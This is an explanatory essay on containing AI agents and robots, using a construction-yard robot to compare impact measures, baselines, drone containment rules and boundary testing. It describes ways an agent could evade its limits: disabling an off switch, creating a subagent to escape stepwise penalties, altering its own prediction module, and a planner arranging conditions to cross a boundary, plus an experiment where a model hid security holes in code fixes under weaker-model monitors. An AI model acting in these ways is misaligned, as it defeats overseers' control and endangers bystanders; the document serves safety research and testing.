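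Critch's example of an electrician suggests a better kind of limit. An electrician may affect a customer's home, but only through the repairs the customer has agreed to. Hacking the thermostat to send emails from the customer's account would exceed that permission, even though a thermostat is electrical. Critch calls this kind of limit a *scope*, and it restricts how the work is done as well as the result. For the yard, the scope might allow drilling up to a stated sound level between nine and five, and lorries on one named road. Any other effect outside the yard would be a violation, even if it helped to finish the job.

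The contractor can't grant all of these permissions alone, because the path and the stream belong to other people. Even when a job can't avoid an effect entirely, it may be able to avoid it at a particular place or time. Hall reports that the trial judge in the Santa Monica case found that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo, because the company could still offer rides at night with cars it had charged during the day. Similarly, the yard robot has to make noise to break concrete, but it doesn't have to do that work at night.

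## Impact measures as a limit on outside effects

An *impact measure* is an attempt to limit outside effects without listing the channels they might take. It is a number for how much an agent's actions change the world compared with a *baseline*, the state or course of events that counts as no change. The agent loses reward in proportion:

total reward = R − λ × d(s, b)

Here R is the reward for the task, s is the state after the action, b is the baseline state and d is the measured difference between s and b. The weight λ (lambda) sets how large the penalty is for a given change.

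In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain that impact penalties are based on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change nobody asked for is probably bad. An impact penalty could deter the robot from silting up the stream even if nobody had thought about silt, whereas a penalty for crossings works only if somebody has defined what counts as a crossing.

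### What counts as no change

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the contractor switched the robot on, but this penalizes the robot for changes it didn't cause. If the council sends workers to dig up the footpath and mend a pipe, the path no longer matches the starting state and the robot loses reward. The robot could avoid the loss by driving the workers away with its horn. Researchers call this *interference*. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a sushi restaurant, where an agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it can't be undone.

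*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for interference. The test removes the task reward and leaves only the impact term. If any behavior then scores higher than the default behavior (staying parked, for example), the measure gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be by now if the agent had never acted. The council would have dug the hole anyway, so the robot loses no reward for it. However, this baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own good work. Suppose a blocked drain in the yard is about to flood the footpath, and the contractor gives the robot 5 units of reward for clearing it. The path would have flooded without the robot, so a dry path counts as a deviation, and the robot loses a little reward at every step that the path stays dry.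 It scores best if it clears the drain, collects the 5 units and blocks the drain again.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Clearing the drain counts as a change once. After that, a dry path is the default, so the robot has no reason to block the drain again.

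But some undoing is useful. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. In the yard, the robot might have to open a gap in an earth bank that keeps muddy water out of the stream. A stepwise measure that looks ahead penalizes the robot for the predicted silt when it opens the gap, say by 2 units. After that, silt in the stream is the default outcome. Closing the gap takes time and does not reduce the penalty, so the robot leaves it open.

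| Baseline | The council digs up the path | The robot clears the drain | The robot opens the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | It drives the workers away | It leaves the drain clear | It closes the gap |
| Inaction from the start | It ignores the workers | It blocks the drain again | It closes the gap |
| Stepwise inaction | It ignores the workers | It leaves the drain clear | It leaves the gap open |

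Krakovna and colleagues suggest using inaction from the start as the baseline and rewarding the agent for every step at which the task remains done, so that it would lose reward by blocking the drain again. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. Many tasks also have no finished state to reward, and an agent that earns reward for as long as it runs has a reason to avoid being switched off. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still unsolved.

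Both inaction baselines also rest on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that an agent driving a car might treat taking its hands off the wheel as the least disruptive action. If a drone's "do nothing" action cuts its motors, the baseline is a crash, so dropping a parcel on the people below may count as hardly any change. Hovering would be a better default for a drone, but someone has to choose a suitable default for each machine.

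### Four measures of change

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a measure that would hold even for a superintelligent system. They describe the world by a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai, and compare forecasts of them with the AI on (X) and off (¬X):

impact = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

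V_w lists the values of all the variables in a possible world w. Suppose the only variable is whether rubble blocks the footpath at five o'clock, and the probability that it does is 0.30 if the robot works and 0.05 if the robot doesn't. The impact is then 0.25.

With billions of variables, an AI should find it hard to gain power without disturbing some. However, the formula as written has a flaw, because adding random variables can shrink the measured impact. If we add ten variables that behave like independent coin tosses, each combination of values becomes 1,024 times less likely, and the impact falls from 0.25 to 0.00024, although the path is just as likely to be blocked. Using half the sum of the differences instead of the largest difference would keep the impact at 0.25. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as one option and mention softer versions.

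*Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, measures which states the agent can still get to. Let N be the number of steps from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves, where γ is a discount factor, and it is 0 if y is out of reach. The impact is the average loss of reachability:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

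where the sum runs over all |S| states y. Suppose the yard has 100 possible states and γ is 1. If the robot loses a brick in the stream and that puts 2 states out of reach, the impact is 0.02. If the bank collapses and 40 states become unreachable, it is 0.4. An older measure checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It would give the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so a robot that had lost one brick would have no further reason to protect the bank.

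*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies n auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for goal i, from now on, if it takes action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

R_AUP = R − (λ/n) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

This is the version in Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The 2019 version divides by the total attainable reward instead of n. AUP counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, because doing so would preserve its ability to pursue every goal.

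Krakovna and colleagues' *future-task approach* pays the agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still do other jobs:

extra reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × E[γ^max(N_i, N′_i)]

F(i) is the probability of future task i. N_i is the number of steps the task would take from the present state, N′_i is the number from the baseline state, and E is an average over chance events. β (beta) is a weight, and D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. Suppose wheeling a barrow along the path takes 10 steps from the baseline state but 30 after the robot has spilled rubble there. With γ at 0.99, the term for that task falls from 0.90 to 0.74. If the robot instead smooths the path so the trip takes 5 steps, the term stays at 0.90, because the formula uses the larger number. The robot therefore gains nothing by making future tasks easier than they would have been without it.

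Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere if nothing in the world happens by chance. When chance is involved, the measure has to compare the agent's world with one where chance events turned out the same way. If a visitor breaks a vase one time in ten, the agent should accept the breakage those times and protect the vase the rest of the time. A simulator can replay the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to make this comparison outside a simulator.

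### A barrel beside the footpath

Suppose the contractor gives the yard robot two auxiliary goals, both defined only on the outside: keeping the footpath passable and keeping the stream clear. A barrel stands in the robot's way. Pushing it aside gains 3 units of reward, but the barrel may roll under the fence. If the robot waits, it could still achieve 10 units for each goal. If it pushes, it could achieve 9 for the path and 10 for the stream, so the average impact is

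(|9 − 10| + |10 − 10|) / 2 = 0.5

With λ = 8, the penalty is 4, which is more than the gain, so the robot does not push the barrel. With λ = 4, the penalty is 2 and the robot pushes it. The decision changes at λ = 6, which is the gain divided by the impact.

One way to choose λ is to start high and lower it until the robot does something useful. Turner and colleagues suggest that this reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, as could happen in the yard. Suppose a normal trip to the skip gains 1 unit and has an impact of 0.25 because of the dust, a gain-to-impact ratio of 4. As the contractor lowers λ from 10, the robot stays parked until λ drops below 6, and then it pushes the barrel. It doesn't start carrying rubble until λ is below 4.

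The choice of goals matters as much. If the contractor adds a third goal that the barrel doesn't affect, such as quiet, the average impact falls to 0.33. With λ = 8 the penalty is then 2.67 and the robot pushes the barrel. Using the sum instead of the average prevents a new goal from weakening the protection of the existing ones in this way. The contractor could write one goal for each channel on the list from the previous section, but then the measure again depends on the list being complete. The people who use the path would probably choose a higher λ than the contractor would, because the contractor pays for delays.

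The penalty also doesn't cap the robot's total impact, because the robot will accept the penalty whenever it gains more than it loses. With λ = 4, every such push leaves the robot 1 unit better off, so it would push ten barrels if there were ten, and the value of the path goal could fall from 10 to 0. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the impacts of several robots can add up in the same way, even if each robot's impact is small.

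A subtler gap is that an attainable value describes what the robot could do for the path, not what it will do. Suppose the path goal gives 1 unit for every minute that the path is clear over the next eight hours. The robot lets a slab slide onto the path. It is strong enough to remove the slab in 2 minutes, so the attainable value falls only from 480 to 478. But the robot doesn't have to remove the slab, and a parent with a pram can't. The stronger the robot, the smaller its penalty for blocking weaker people. For outside effects, it seems better to measure whether the path is clear than whether the robot could clear it.

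### Experiments in small worlds

The early tests used *gridworlds*, in which an agent moves one square at a time. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and measures in several gridworlds, with 20 runs for each combination. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the sushi. With inaction from the start, discounted relative reachability led it to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on the belt, where it would break. With stepwise inaction, both measures avoided both problems. The older reachability measure failed with every baseline in a world where the agent had to move a box without pushing it into a corner.

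The researchers tried eight values for the penalty's weight and kept the one with the best safety score, which was hidden from the agent. A contractor has no such score for a real yard, so these tests show that a good weight exists but not how to find it.

In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. In each gridworld the agent had to avoid one behavior: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

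| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impact penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, no look-ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
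| AUP, stepwise, with look-ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

As few as five random goals were enough to deter side effects, even though none referred explicitly to crates or people. Turner and colleagues suggest that damage tends to make many goals harder at once, so protecting a few arbitrary goals also protects the ones people care about. That is encouraging for a contractor who can't list everything that needs protecting. But these worlds had only dozens of states, so a random goal was likely to involve the crate.

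Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task approach in 2020. The exact version avoided both interference and side effects in every world where they could run it, but it ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode in that puzzle, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

SafeLife, a test environment Wainwright and Eckersley released in 2019, is much harder. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbors they have, so disturbing one cell can change a distant pattern many steps later. The agent earns points for building patterns or removing red cells, and its reward doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns around it. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without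 the agent.

In 2020, Turner and colleagues trained AUP agents on four SafeLife tasks using a single auxiliary goal that a small network had derived from random exploration. They compared them with agents that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without an impact penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
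| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The method cut side effects by more than half while earning more reward, which was a real advance on the gridworlds. A simple penalty for any difference from the starting state caused even fewer side effects in two of the static tasks, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. This is the starting-state problem again, and it could also arise in a yard beside a public path, where there is plenty of random change. The agents were also tested in the same worlds they had trained in, and a quarter to three quarters of the side effects remained.

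None of the experiments described in this section tested an impact measure on a physical robot. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a related idea to robot planning, with simulated blocks. A robot has to put block A in a red region and, later, block B in a blue one. An ordinary planner moves block F out of the way into the blue region, and then has to move it again for the second task. A planner that estimates the effort future tasks will take puts F where it won't get in the way later, which takes slightly more effort at first. The yard robot could use the same method to avoid stacking rubble where the lorry will need to park.

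### Letting λ adjust itself

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the two parts of AUP that are hardest to supply. They use scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models or simple checking programs, in place of computed attainable values. They also adjust λ while the agent works rather than fixing it in advance.

At each step the agent proposes several actions with a utility U for each, and the program picks the one with the highest

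U(s, a) − λ × Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

Here q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a safe default action. After the action, the program observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the weight:

λ ← λ + η × (ℓ − α)

where α is the violation rate that the operator will accept and η is the step size. This resembles the automatic penalties of constrained training, but it continues after deployment. Overman and Bayati prove that after T steps the average loss is at most

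α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks.

Suppose the yard robot can push a barrel at every step. Each push gains 3 units and shifts the overseers' scores by 1 in total, so the robot refuses once λ reaches 3. With α = 0.05, η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, every push raises λ by 0.095. The robot pushes 32 barrels before it first refuses, and 35 in the first 100 steps, just under the bound of 36. After that it pushes a barrel at one step in 20. If λ starts at 3, the bound for the first 100 steps falls to 6, so λ should start high for a machine beside a public path.

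The main test used 300 real software bugs. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each bug, and half the time the researchers told it to hide a security hole in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each fix after seeing it with four random files from the project. The program chose a sabotaged fix in 5.0% of cases when the target was 5%, and in 9.7% when the target was 10%. Without oversight, the figure was 55%.

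However, the agent became much less useful. It solved 29% of the bugs without oversight and 12% when it always used the safe default. With the 5% target it solved 14.3%, so most of the benefit of the stronger fixes was lost. The loss was smaller in a text adventure game. With a 10% target, ethical violations fell from 21.5% of steps to 10.9%, and the average score fell from 54 to 49.

Adjusting λ helps most when conditions change. In one software test, the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% for 100 bugs. Adjusting λ with a 5% target held the rate of sabotaged fixes in that period to 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a system that adjusted a voting threshold instead. Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed λ in a gridworld where wildlife was plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. At nearly equal violation rates, their method earned more reward, 70 against 62.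 In a sample winter run, it visited 36 squares to AUP's 19 but did almost three times as much harm. They call this the right trade-off because winter was safer, but people living near a robot might object if it took more risks because the previous week had been quiet.

Like the cost budgets used in training, the bound covers only an average. If the contractor scores every violation as 1, a barrel of oil in the stream counts the same as a brick on the path. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes and should complement checks on individual actions. The default action must also be harmless, which is hard to arrange for a drone. Finally, the program needs feedback on whether each action did harm. The researchers could provide this in the software test because they knew which fixes they had sabotaged, but the yard's sensors would miss some violations.

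### Harm that arrives later

If a robot weakens a stream bank in the afternoon and the bank collapses overnight, a measure that looks only one step ahead will miss the damage. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch world, disabling the switch preserved 250 units of attainable value. But an agent that waited one step could still disable the switch on the next step, so the one-step comparison gave a difference of only 1.

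The standard way to account for delayed effects is an *inaction rollout*, in which a model predicts what follows if the agent acts now and then does nothing, and what follows if it does nothing from now on. Turner and colleagues' agents looked nine steps ahead, which was enough in a world that lasted 20 steps. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 formula has no cut-off but gives later effects less weight. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and each step takes a second, a permanent change that begins ten minutes later has 0.2% of its full weight. With one-hour steps, a collapse twelve hours later has 89% of its full weight. A contractor could therefore run a second calculation with longer steps for effects like silt and unstable heaps, though it would still need a model that can predict when a bank will collapse.

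### Building a second agent

An agent might also avoid the penalty by getting another agent to do the work. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that such a *subagent* completely undermines every impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline. Suppose the planner starts a second robot and tells it to clear the yard as fast as possible. From then on, the baseline in which the first robot does nothing this step already includes the second robot throwing rubble over the fence, so the first robot is not penalized for it.

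One reply is that the first robot is penalized when it starts the second, because a rollout from that moment includes everything the second robot will do. In a comment on the same post, Armstrong answers that the penalty for creating a subagent must exceed the penalties the agent would incur without one. If starting the second robot adds a single penalty of 10 units and then reduces the penalty for each barrel by 2 units, the reductions offset the initial penalty after five barrels. Armstrong also doubts that anyone can define a subagent well enough to ban it.

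Using inaction from the start as the baseline handles some of these cases, because the baseline world never contains the second robot. According to the same post, a subagent then makes no difference to a measure based on facts about the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's. Measures based on the agent's own abilities remain vulnerable. *Appendix*, a companion post on how a subagent could become powerful, notes that a powerful subagent has many ways to fix the first agent's expected rewards and so keep that agent's penalty very low. For example, the second robot could hold the first one back whenever the first one's abilities would otherwise rise above the baseline. This is another reason to measure the path and the stream directly, although the contractor then has to deal with offsetting.

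### Relying on the agent's own predictions

In most of these designs, the agent estimates its own impact. If it doesn't know that the barrel contains oil, it will predict no effect on the stream and incur no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that an agent might change its own prediction module. An agent committed to low impact might want its later versions to stay committed too, but this argument doesn't fully reassure them. If the penalty is defined as the output of a particular module, the agent can alter that module, much as the yard robot could move a boundary post.

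Better prediction creates a different problem, because almost any action eventually changes the weather, and an agent that could trace every consequence would find a large impact in everything it did. Lindner and colleagues conclude that more capable predictors need more intelligent impact measures. It helps to measure impact with coarser variables, such as whether a path is passable instead of where every brick is, but an advanced system might change the variables it uses.

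The contractor can measure some baselines instead of predicting them. The stream meter above the yard shows roughly what the water would be like without the robot, so the difference between its reading and that of the meter below measures the robot's impact without relying on the robot's calculations. This measurement comes too late to replace a forecast. Overman and Bayati's separate overseers partly address effects that no meter can detect, but they too need information about the oil.

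### Work that is meant to change something

A penalty strong enough to prevent harm can also keep the agent from doing its task. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent never reached its goal when the penalty weight λ was above 1, and in SafeLife it stopped moving at high values. A measure that counts every change also penalizes a robot as much for cleaning a stream as for polluting it by the same amount.

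Armstrong and Levinstein's main remedy is to exempt the effects people want, which are easier to specify than all the harmful ones. They also describe a method for aiming a laser at an asteroid. Two AIs each work out one coordinate, and each assumes the other is switched off, so neither expects to have any impact. They note this fails for robots that can move around and see each other working.

In the yard example, the contractor could exempt effects within the agreed scope of the job, such as the removal of rubble in the skip. But exempted effects can still be unsafe. If the measure ignores everything in the skip, the robot can also put the barrel there without penalty, and a lorry will then carry the oil out of the yard.

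## Testing a claim that the boundary will hold

The neighbours will want to know how anyone can tell that the containment works, whatever mix of walls, filters, penalties and impact measures the contractor chooses. The claim "the robot stays inside the yard" is hard to test. A month without a crossing seems to confirm it, but after a crossing the contractor can always reply that the ground was unusually wet or that the bar wasn't part of the robot. For evidence to be able to disprove the claim, it must specify in advance details such as which ground conditions it covers and what counts as part of the robot.

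| Part of the claim | What the contractor might write |
|---|---|
| Machine | This robot with this software version, its arm, and any load up to 60 kg |
| Boundary | The surveyed edge of the yard, measured from the outermost point of the robot or its load |
| Conditions | At most 1 m/s, on dry concrete or level wet clay |
| Failure rate | Fewer than one crossing in 10,000 working hours |
| Fallback action | The robot brakes, and stops within 1.5 m |
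| Attacker | The robot's own planner and anyone who talks to it from the path, but nobody with tools or the key that signs the map |

Software counts as part of the robot. If the supplier replaces the planner's model, the contractor has a different robot, and the old robot's record may no longer support the claim that the boundary will hold.

### Containment tiers for drones

Drone regulators already quantify most of these items, though not the attacker. In Europe and Britain, operators of riskier flights follow a method called SORA (specific operations risk assessment). Part of it concerns how likely a drone is to leave its *operational volume*, the planned flight area plus the contingency volume around it. SORA has three levels of containment, and EASA's September 2025 text sets the same basic limits as the text the CAA adopted under its Decision 46.

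| Level | Leaving the operational volume, by numbers | The same, by design | Leaving the ground risk buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Fewer than one exit per 1,000 flight hours | No probable single failure causes an exit | No requirement |
| Medium | Fewer than one exit per 1,000 flight hours | No probable single failure causes an exit | No single failure causes an exit |
| High | Fewer than one exit per 10,000 flight hours | No remote single failure causes an exit | No single failure causes an exit |

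For the operational volume, the operator can use either the numbers or the design argument. Engineers expect a *probable* failure at least once in a drone's working life. A *remote* failure is unlikely to happen to any one drone but will probably happen several times across all drones of that type. So if a motor controller usually burns out once in a drone's life, the burnout must not send the drone out of its volume at any level. If only one drone in 50 ever has the fault, that requirement applies only at the high level.

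At the medium level, the drone may leave its operational volume as often as at the low level, but no single failure may take it past the buffer where it is supposed to come down. As evidence, both regulators accept a tether, an independent flight termination system, or a second flight control system that ends the flight in a controlled way. The CAA also lists a monitor that triggers when something critical, such as navigation, fails. Software whose errors could lead directly to the drone passing the buffer must also be developed to a recognised standard.

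A tether can satisfy the high level too. EASA asks for a line short enough to keep the drone in its volume, strong enough to hold 1.5 times the largest expected load, and safe from the propellers. Its list doesn't cover a machine that unhooks its own line. The CAA's *COT*, which covers tethered flights, has similar conditions on length and strength.

Each level is the lower of two ratings: *integrity*, meaning how well a safety measure works, and *assurance*, meaning how certain anyone can be of that. An excellent design with poor evidence therefore counts as low under the CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*. EASA accepts the applicant's own declaration at the low level and asks for supporting evidence, such as tests or analysis, at the medium level. At the high level, the operator should use a drone whose design EASA has verified. Decision 46 was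 stricter at the low level, where applicants still had to send the CAA evidence.

### Who lives next door

The level an operator needs depends on how many people are outside the boundary. EASA defines an *adjacent ground area* around the flight, which extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. The operator calculates the average population density there and checks for large outdoor gatherings within 1 km.

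The other input is the flight's SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level), a score from I to VI. A higher score means a riskier operation, for which the rest of SORA already demands a drone and crew that rarely lose control. Such a flight therefore needs less extra containment. For a drone up to 3 m across and slower than 35 m/s, over people without shelter, EASA's levels are:

| Average people per km² | SAIL I–II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V–VI |
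|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Under 5,000 | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Under 50,000 | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| No limit | Not allowed | Not allowed | Medium | Low |

A nearby gathering of 40,000 to 400,000 people puts the flight in at least the third row, whatever the average density. "Not allowed" means the operator must move the flight, raise its SAIL or apply under the stricter rules for certified aircraft.

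EASA uses the average density because it assumes that a runaway drone flies off in a random direction for a random time. Suppose the adjacent area covers 78 km², with a town of 4,000 people in one square kilometre and 100 people per square kilometre elsewhere. The average is 150 people per square kilometre, so low containment is enough in every column. But if something on board steers for the town, the relevant density is 4,000, which would call for medium containment at SAIL I or II.

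The British figures are changing. The CAA's *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance* (Decision 60, 3 July 2026) revised the containment section and other parts of the British method. According to Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA*, operators can now meet the low level by declaration, and they face slightly lower requirements if their safety measures also protect people in the adjacent area.

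In an earlier draft, the CAA (2025) proposed limits for SAIL I and II on leaving the operational volume, ranging from one exit per 100 hours beside a low-risk area to one per 10,000 hours. Where a limit on leaving the buffer applied, it ranged from one exit per 1,000 hours to one per million hours. In the accompanying consultation, the CAA (2025) acknowledged that this was more complex than a single rule but argued that it would spare operators needlessly strict requirements in quiet places. The final limits are in the adopted text and may differ from those in the draft.

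### How many hours of testing a rate needs

Suppose that crossings happen at random, r times an hour on average. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−rT)

which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a machine therefore has to run without a crossing for

T = 3 / r

hours. That is 3,000 hours for a limit of one crossing per 1,000 hours, and 30,000 hours for one per 10,000. A robot that works 2,000 hours a year would need 15 years. If it crosses once during the test, the requirement rises to about 47,000 hours.

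Shorter trials are weak evidence. A robot that crosses the boundary once per 1,000 hours on average, ten times too often, still has a 37% chance of finishing a 1,000-hour trial without crossing.

EASA uses the same arithmetic for tests of a drone's general reliability. It asks for at least 30 hours without a failure at SAIL I, 300 at SAIL II and 3,000 at SAIL III, and considers this kind of testing infeasible from SAIL IV up. The hours must represent the operator's real flights, including those at the edge of what the drone can do. Authorities may let operators pool their hours if their drones and procedures are equivalent. Operators of AI agent fleets could do the same, but only while every machine runs the same software.

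The contractor can shorten the test by splitting the claim in two. The robot crosses the boundary only if it gets close enough to the edge to trigger the enforcement layer and the layer then fails. If the robot triggers the layer less than once per 100 hours, and the layer fails less than once per 100 triggers, crossings happen less than once per 10,000 hours. About 300 hours of normal work without a trigger would support the first figure, and about 300 successful forced stops would support the second. At five minutes each, the stops take 25 hours, so the whole test takes 325 hours instead of 30,000, although the combined confidence is closer to 90%.

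This shortcut assumes that the forced stops resemble the ones that occur in normal operation. If the robot mostly reaches the edge because its position estimate has drifted, the layer may be using the same bad estimate, and 300 forced stops with good reception would not reveal the problem.

A crossing rate that seems fine for one machine can also add up across a fleet. If 10,000 machines run continuously and each crosses once per 10,000 hours, the fleet averages one crossing an hour. If one crossing in 100 injures somebody, someone is hurt about every four days. A fleet also collects test hours quickly, since 10,000 machines can log 30,000 hours in a single afternoon. But they all run the same software, perhaps in the same weather, so an afternoon without crossings is poor evidence of how the machines will behave over a wet month.

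### When the faults are not random

All of these calculations assume that crossings happen by chance. Suppose the yard robot crosses only when it is carrying the heaviest slab, its battery is nearly flat and the clay is wet. In ordinary work, the first condition holds in one hour out of 100, the second in one out of 100 and the third in one out of 10. If they are independent, they coincide in one hour out of 100,000, and a 30,000-hour test would have about a 74% chance of finding no crossings. But the planner chooses the slab and decides when to recharge. If it learns that this combination lets the robot cross, it can arrange the first two conditions and wait for rain, and the robot can then cross in one hour out of 10.

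The split claim breaks down in a similar way. A layer that fails once in 100 triggers is adequate for a robot that triggers it once per 100 hours. If a planner tries to cross the boundary once a minute, the same layer lets the robot out after 100 minutes on average.

EASA doesn't claim that its drone rules cover this. It excludes security from the scope of its method and distinguishes errors from failures, defining a failure as something that stops a component from working as intended. If a drone's planner flies it out while every part works, the drone has arguably not failed, just as a drone that opens its hook on command has not failed. It could therefore pass the design test for containment and still leave. An independent termination system would still stop it, which is a good reason to prefer evidence of such a system for an AI agent.

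Crossings by different machines may not be independent either. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that a sophisticated attacker, whether a state or a rogue AI agent, could exploit a single vulnerability shared by many robots. Suppose such a flaw makes all 10,000 machines cross their boundaries together, once every 10,000 hours. The average is still one crossing per machine per 10,000 hours, but the emergency services face 10,000 crossings at once instead of one an hour.

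So the contractor needs two kinds of evidence. Failure rates are suitable for skids, worn brakes and lost signals. The planner calls for an argument that covers every command it could send, based on something like the strength of a wall or an independent power cut-off, and a determined attempt to prove that argument wrong. If the attempt fails, the contractor should report that particular testers, with a certain amount of time and access, did not find a way out, rather than report a failure rate.

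### A test sequence

The contractor can begin by redrawing the boundary through the middle of the yard, so that a robot that crosses it during a test ends up on rubble and not among pedestrians.

| Test | What the contractor does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Approach at full speed | Drives the robot at the line, straight and at a slant, from a script instead of the planner | Every part of the robot stops inside |
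| Sensor and link faults | Disconnects or blocks one sensor or link at a time, then two together | The robot stops |
| Stale map | Loads an old map with a valid signature | The robot doesn't start |
| Altered markers | Moves a post while the robot is working | The layer detects the mismatch and stops the robot |
| Heavy loads | Repeats the first test with the heaviest slab and the longest bar, on the wettest ground | The robot stops within the promised distance |
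| Unusual instructions | Gives the planner conflicting, urgent or unauthorised requests to leave | The planner declines, or the layer stops the robot |
| Outside effects | Has the robot dig and release loads close to the line | Nothing passes the line beyond the agreed limits |
| Recovery | Starts the robot with its arm already over the line | It alerts a person and comes back only by a safe route |

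The first test comes before the others because it checks the boundary layer alone. The planner doesn't drive the robot, because a run without crossings might only mean that the planner had kept away from the boundary. The robot has to approach at full speed, since a slower run would make weak brakes look adequate. About 300 approaches without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 100 fails.

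In every run, the contractor should record whether the robot crossed the line and the smallest value of h, the distance left between the robot and the line. A robot that stops 2 cm short in a hundred runs has zero crossings, the same as one that stops a metre short each time, but it will probably cross on the next wet day.

Testing combinations of faults takes more work than testing single faults, because ten possible faults make 45 pairs and each pair may need testing at several places along the boundary. EASA accepts that deliberately causing failures can help to demonstrate containment, and a test is passed if containment is not lost. However, EASA has not yet settled how to run such tests, and it gives credit for them case by case.

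Recovery needs a test because the robot may have to choose between fixing the problem itself and calling for a person. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) includes this choice in its safety assessment, on the grounds that checking whether a robot accepts or refuses a command doesn't show how it handles a risk once the task is under way.

After the scripted tests, the contractor could give a planner the explicit goal of getting the robot over the temporary line. Ideally this planner would be more capable than the one that will do the job, and it should keep its notes between attempts, since a working robot might do the same. If any attempt succeeds, the contractor should fix the weakness and restart the relevant tests, because the earlier results came from the robot before the repair.

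### What robot surveys and benchmarks leave out

Few published tests resemble this sequence. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 58 studies of attacks on robots that run on large AI models and 61 studies of defences, up to 15 August 2026. Each study could count toward several categories.

| Part of the system | Attack studies | Defence studies |
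|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Commands, code and tools for action | 29 | 46 |
| Robot's estimate of its position and surroundings | 4 | 8 |
| Memory and retrieved information | 2 | 2 |
| Networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |

A geofence depends on the third row, which very few researchers have attacked directly. Liu and colleagues note that defences often use the robot's picture of the world to decide whether an action is safe, but little work examines how an attacker could corrupt that picture. They caution that the number of papers measures academic attention, not danger. Still, a contractor who reads that an action filter blocks most published attacks learns little about what happens when the filter has the wrong position for the robot.

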